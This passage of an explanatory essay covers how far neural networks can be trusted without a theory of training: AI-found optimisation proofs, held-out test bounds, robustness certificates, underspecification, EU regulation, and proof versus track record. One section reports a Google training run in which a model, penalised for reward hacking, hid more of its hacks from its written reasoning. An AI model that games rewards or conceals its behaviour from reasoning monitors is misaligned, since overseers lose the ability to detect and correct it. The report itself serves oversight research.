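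A second objection is that language models are far too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts are already useful. Their examples include μP, which supports this claim, and theoretically motivated optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, whose benefits were more modest in Wen and colleagues' tests.

Some critics say that a model's behaviour, such as its abilities and goals, is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to describe it. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. But physics rarely predicts what an animal will do, so even a successful learning mechanics might not answer the questions that most concern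 users.

Others argue that what the field really needs is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues partly agree and include such a theory in their programme. It may be the hardest part, because the exact solutions depend on simple artificial data, and nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs or text.

The last objection is that AI will develop a theory of deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do this suddenly on its own, and expect breakthroughs to come from experts who work with AI. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

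### Proofs by AI

Since that reply, in April 2026, AI has produced many new proofs about optimisation, mostly for convex problems. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025), Jang and Ryu had already used GPT-5 Pro to prove that the parameters, not only the loss, converge under a classic method with momentum. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the same model proved that gradient descent's improvements shrink from step to step for learning rates up to 1.5/L, raising the limit from 1/L, although people had already published a wider range.

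A more important result concerns learning-rate schedules. For gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, the textbook bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps, and momentum can improve this to 1/T². Plain gradient descent can reach about 1/T^1.27 if it occasionally takes a very long step. In *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent*, Ma and Chen (2026) present a proof, developed by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, that no schedule fixed in advance can match momentum. For any such schedule, there is a convex loss on which the error shrinks no faster than about 1/T^1.93.

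The proof constructs a loss that the given schedule minimizes slowly. It selects some of the long steps and arranges the loss so that each one lands at a point in a new direction, at right angles to the earlier ones, where the loss must still be reduced. *Stronger Lower Bounds for (Non-)Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2026), which also used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, soon tightened the limit to about 1/T^1.64. If we ignore constants, cutting the worst-case error ten-thousandfold takes 100 times as many steps with momentum, about 1,400 times as many with the best known schedule, and at least 280 times as many with any schedule. These results cover neither deep networks nor schedules that adapt during training.

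Some AI-assisted proofs cover problems closer to neural networks. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves fast global convergence for two-layer networks with no activation function, like the toy network.

Another proof, in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026), shows that when a loss has sharp corners, its average over a finite training set can have false minima that its average over all possible data lacks. Theorists often hope that when the loss over all possible data has a simple shape, the training loss has the same shape. The paper's human authors had left the question open in 2021. They suspected the answer but could not prove it until ChatGPT suggested counting the false minima in a thin region, whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples.

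*Deep lifts* (2026) separates the effect of a network's design from that of its optimiser by studying a learner that picks at random among all the parameter settings that fit the training data. It proves that deep networks can generalise even with this learner, so the optimiser need not be the only reason networks generalise. The authors call this random selection an unrealistic way to learn.

AI has made the search for proofs much easier. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) presents a solution, found with AI, to a published open problem about measuring how steep a network's output can be. Other people solved the same problem with AI at about the same time. According to the paper, prompting a language model with such a problem requires no expertise in the subject.

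*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an unreleased OpenAI model, but none is about training a deep network. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. One group concerns PPAD, the class behind the hardness results for min-max problems, and another concerns the memory and data needed for linear regression. One likely reason training is missing is that nobody has yet written down what a theorem about training on real photographs or text should assume, whereas the Unique Games Conjecture was already stated precisely.

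## How far can a network be trusted without a theory of its training?

Trusting a finished network to behave well is different from trusting a training method to produce a good network on its next run, and most of the missing theorems concern the method. Once training has ended, anyone can examine the network directly and gain assurances about its behavior, some of them fully proved. These assurances hold equally well whether the network trained smoothly or needed forty restarts.

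### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose an engineer has a trained classifier and 10,000 labelled examples that played no part in training it. On each example, the network is right with some fixed but unknown probability, which is its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the compression bounds, limits how far the measured accuracy can stray from the true one. For n examples,

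probability that they differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / (2n))

With n = 10,000, ε is about 0.0136. If the network classifies 9,500 examples correctly, its true accuracy is between 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or on how training went, so it would hold even for random weights. The margin is also wider than necessary, since the usual normal approximation gives only 0.4 points for an accuracy near 95%. No generalisation bound that relies on training data alone gives a margin nearly this narrow for a deep network.

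The guarantee has two conditions, and engineers often break both. One is that the test examples come at random from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about average performance on such inputs. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, the contract no longer applies, and the formula does not limit how far accuracy can fall.

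The other condition is that nobody used the test set to choose the network. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. For the margin to hold for all of them at once, ln 40 in the formula must become ln 40,000, which widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The increase is small, but the correction works only if the engineer settled on all 1,000 networks before seeing any test scores.

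The error can be much larger if later choices depend on earlier scores. If 1,000 programs guess at random on a test with two equally common answers, about half of them will score slightly above 50% by luck. If we reverse the answers of the others and take the majority answer of all 1,000 for each question, the result scores about 60% on this test set, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Few people would do this on purpose, but an engineer who keeps adjusting a network to raise its score on one test set is doing something similar, though less efficiently.

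Average accuracy can also hide failure on a particular group. A network with 95% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data. Testing each group separately can reveal this, but there are often too few examples. In a test set of skin photographs used by D'Amour and colleagues, only 109 images showed people with one of the darker skin types, which gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points for that group.

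### A certificate from random noise

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated distance of one input will alter the answer. For large networks, the most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. Others had proposed it with looser guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. (This is the same Jeremy Cohen who later reported the edge of stability.)

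The method makes many copies of an image and adds separate Gaussian noise to each. The noise has standard deviation σ for every pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network classifies each copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. This procedure is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

Suppose the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". An attacker then alters the photograph by δ, a list of changes with length |δ| (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The noisy copies now spread around a different point, so that share may fall. We know only the 90% figure about the network, so we have to find the network with that figure whose share would fall the most.

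Only the direction of the attacker's change matters, because the attack leaves the noise distribution the same in every other direction. Along the direction of the attack, the copies form a bell curve around the original photograph, and the attack moves the curve forward by |δ|. The worst network answers "cat" at the points furthest back, because the move reduces their probability by the largest factor. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attack, with "cat" behind it and another answer in front.

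For 90% of the original copies to lie behind the boundary, it must be 1.28 standard deviations ahead of the original photograph. The attack moves the centre of the curve towards the boundary, and the share of "cat" answers becomes

Φ(1.28 − |δ|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as the number in brackets is positive, which means that |δ| must be less than 1.28σ. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 could lower the share of "cat" answers to 61% at worst, so "cat" would still win.

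With more than two classes, the formula is

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the share of the most common answer, p₂ is the share of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. If "cat" has 90% and "dog" has the remaining 10%, this again gives 0.64. If no other answer has more than 5%, the radius grows to 0.73.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes nothing about the network, which is crucial because it is unclear what regularity modern networks have. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

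The computer has to estimate these shares from a sample, so a certificate has a small probability of being wrong. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and limited this probability to 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that the true share is above about 99.93%. This caps the radius at 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5.

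### What these certificates cost and leave out

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Hedayatnia and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before the classifier receives the image. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and produces a slightly wrong picture, so they searched for the noise that caused the most damaging mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares their certificates on ImageNet with those of Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius, and ordinary accuracy is the vote's accuracy on unaltered images.

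| Radius | Cohen and colleagues: certified | Ordinary | Hedayatnia and colleagues: certified | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

Certified accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points in six years. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so by the formula for held-out tests, each of their figures has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

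Larger radii require more noise, which hides detail that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls from 79% to 68%. Without noise, a larger, related classifier reaches 88.6%, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). In that study's own experiments, taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy, so the trade-off does not depend only on the amount of noise.

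The certified changes are also very small. A change of length 1 could alter a single pixel by the full brightness range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Attackers, however, usually spread their changes over the whole image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees the answer only if each number changes by no more than a third of a level. With a radius of 3, the limit is two levels. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this simple conversion from a radius to a limit on each number can match the best certificates for such limits.

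Gaussian noise certifies a round region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes with other kinds of noise. But many harmless changes are far outside any of these regions. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet it changes most of the pixel values, often by much more than two levels. Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar breed of cat changes them even more.

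A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog on 90% of the noisy copies, the wrong answer gets a radius of 0.64 too. Measuring how often certified answers are right still requires a held-out test.

### Networks with a built-in limit on steepness

Another kind of certificate avoids random sampling. Suppose a network separates two classes by whether its score is above or below zero, and the score can change by at most K times the length of any change to the input. K is called a Lipschitz constant. If K = 4, an input with a score of 2 has a certified radius of 2/4 = 0.5, because no smaller change can bring the score to zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that such a certificate needs only one run of the network, compared with 10,000 for smoothing.

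Almost every standard network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but after ordinary training nobody knows its value. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives an upper limit, but it may be too loose to be useful. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by at most a factor of 2, the product is about a million, and a score of 10 has a certified radius of only 0.00001. The true constant may be far smaller, because a change that one layer stretches the most is rarely one that the next layer also stretches the most.

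Engineers can avoid this problem by using only layers that never stretch their inputs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep each main weight matrix orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect a vector but not change its length. The product of the layers' limits is then exactly 1. An ordinary gradient step would spoil this property, so they turn each update into a small rotation and multiply the matrix by it. They approximate the rotation to save time, and after each pass through the data they remove the accumulated error by replacing the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

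The restriction also rules out standard parts. Attention has no simple limit on how sharply its output can change with its input. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution, which combines each pixel with its neighbours, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Their network therefore moves information by shifting parts of it to neighbouring positions.

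Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points at radius 1 over the earlier networks. Their certificates cover the same small changes as those from smoothing, but hold with certainty rather than with high probability.

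An engineer has to build this limit into the network from the start, whereas smoothing can work with an existing network. In both cases, the certificate holds even if training goes badly. A LipNeXt network that had learned nothing would still have valid certificates, but for useless answers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts such methods with adversarial training, which has no formal guarantee.

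### Equal scores, different behaviour

Held-out tests and certificates don't show how a network will behave on realistic inputs that differ from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues showed that two networks can have the same test score and still behave differently on such inputs. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these networks an engineer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed.

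They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet with identical settings but different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million other images. The table gives each group's average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies. The middle four rows use test images heavily altered by a program, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

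| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's score on standard images barely predicted its score on altered images, and its score on one kind of alteration was a poor predictor of its score on others. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16% of even the standard images, and on about half the images in ObjectNet. BiT was more accurate throughout, but its scores still varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on standard ones.

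D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, by more than chance would easily explain. Two copies gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could have received either copy, and the standard test would not have shown which to prefer.

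The results for skin conditions were weaker. Ten copies varied more within some skin types than overall, but this seemed unlikely to be chance for only one type, which had 798 images. D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. They also tested copies of a language model on working out whom a pronoun refers to. The copies were almost equally accurate (96.0% to 96.5%) but relied to different degrees on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

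Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a network learns a misleading cue because it predicts the right answer in the data. Another team found that a classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Ink does predict cancer in those photographs, so using it raises the test score, and training pushes every copy of the network to use it. Removing the marked photographs or collecting data from several clinics might help. With underspecification, the data allow a good solution and training can find it, but a bad solution can score just as well on the test.

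These networks date from 2020 and are small by current standards, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The argument still applies, because it requires only that many networks fit the same data. It also implies that training tricks matter more than they seem to. A learning-rate schedule chosen to prevent loss spikes, for example, may also affect how the network handles images from a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check directly for each behaviour that the intended use requires, and add that selecting for these behaviours need not lower the score on the standard test. But someone has to think of each test, and a clinic cannot test how a network handles a camera it has never seen.

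### A penalty with an unintended effect

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another source of evidence. People can read this reasoning to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Whether reading it gives any assurance depends heavily on how training went.

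Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

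Suppose the model had used 100 shortcuts at the start and failed to mention 11 of them. If the total then rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled, but anyone who relied on a search for suspicious words, which showed a fall of 61%, would have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although it is only one comparison. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

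A smoothing certificate would be valid whatever penalty the engineers had used, but the value of written reasoning as evidence depends on how the model was trained, because training can change the reasoning and the behaviour separately. To judge such evidence, an outsider needs to know which rewards and penalties the developers applied, which a test of the finished model may not reveal. Accurate training records can supply this information without any theory, though a theory that could predict how rewards and penalties affect reasoning and behaviour would be more useful still. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an early attempt to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

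### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general requirements. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. They must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must cope with errors and faults as well as possible, for instance by having a backup. Developers must also take suitable measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Other articles require testing against thresholds set in advance and monitoring after the system goes on sale.

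None of this requires a proof or an explanation of why training worked. The word "appropriate" leaves much to technical standards and to the judgment of whoever assesses the system. A developer could presumably satisfy these articles with held-out tests, stress tests, attacks and, where practical, certificates.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

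The AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance, which covers training in more detail than the Act does, on machine learning that assists pilots and other staff or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the data cover them. It also asks for quantified limits on how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data, and for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is.

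Learning theory cannot yet supply a useful limit of that kind for most deep networks, but a large held-out test can. The requested stability analysis addresses part of the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found, since it concerns whether a small change in training would produce a very different network. This request also makes the EASA guidance one of the few official documents to cover the training method as well as its result.

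Simon and colleagues argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate, and that with a theory, regulators would know which quantities to ask about. The European rules show that regulators can start without a theory by asking for evidence about results, though they may be asking for the wrong measurements.

### Proof or track record

Hu and colleagues argue for proofs in systems where failure is dangerous, such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. A network that resists every known attack may fail against the next one, as many published defences did, but a new attack cannot invalidate a valid certificate. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went much further, arguing that provable safety is the only path to advanced AI that people can control. The Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman calls mathematics critical to a rigorous understanding of a technology's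 foundations, and applies this to AI in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026).

The main objection is that the most important requirements have no mathematical form. One can prove that no change to the input shorter than 0.64 alters the network's answer, because that statement is precise. Proving that "the car never hits a pedestrian" would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, plus a correct model of the road, the weather, the brakes and other drivers. Even with a valid proof, the car could still crash if the model was wrong. If AI gets better at finding proofs, someone will still have to check that the statement proved is the one that matters.

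This objection is convincing for complete systems, but not for their parts. An engineer can let a network propose actions and have a short conventional program block any that break a fixed rule, such as a maximum speed. The engineer can prove that the program always enforces the rule without understanding the network. The proof covers only that rule, and it holds only if the speedometer works.

Others would judge a network by its tested record. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades while pharmacologists disagreed about how it relieves pain, and clinical trials justified the prescriptions. By the same reasoning, a network that has read a million scans accurately deserves some trust, even if no one can explain its training.

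The comparison with medicine holds as long as the product and its use stay the same. A factory makes every batch of a medicine to match the one in the trial. Retraining a network, even with the same data and settings, is more like making a new medicine that happened to pass the same trial, as the retina classifiers show. A network may also face attackers, who, unlike patients, deliberately search for cases in which it fails.

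A record of past performance is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a system has worked n times without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any single cause. Showing this by experience alone would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many hours, and the network could not change during that time.

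Engineers can make the task easier with a backup. If a separate system catches all but one in a thousand of the network's failures, the network itself can fail as often as once in a million hours. The same fleet could demonstrate that rate in about five weeks. But this calculation holds only if the backup's chance of missing a failure doesn't depend on how severe or unusual the failure is. If fog confuses the network's camera and the backup uses the same camera, both may fail together, and five weeks without a failure in clear weather would not reveal this.
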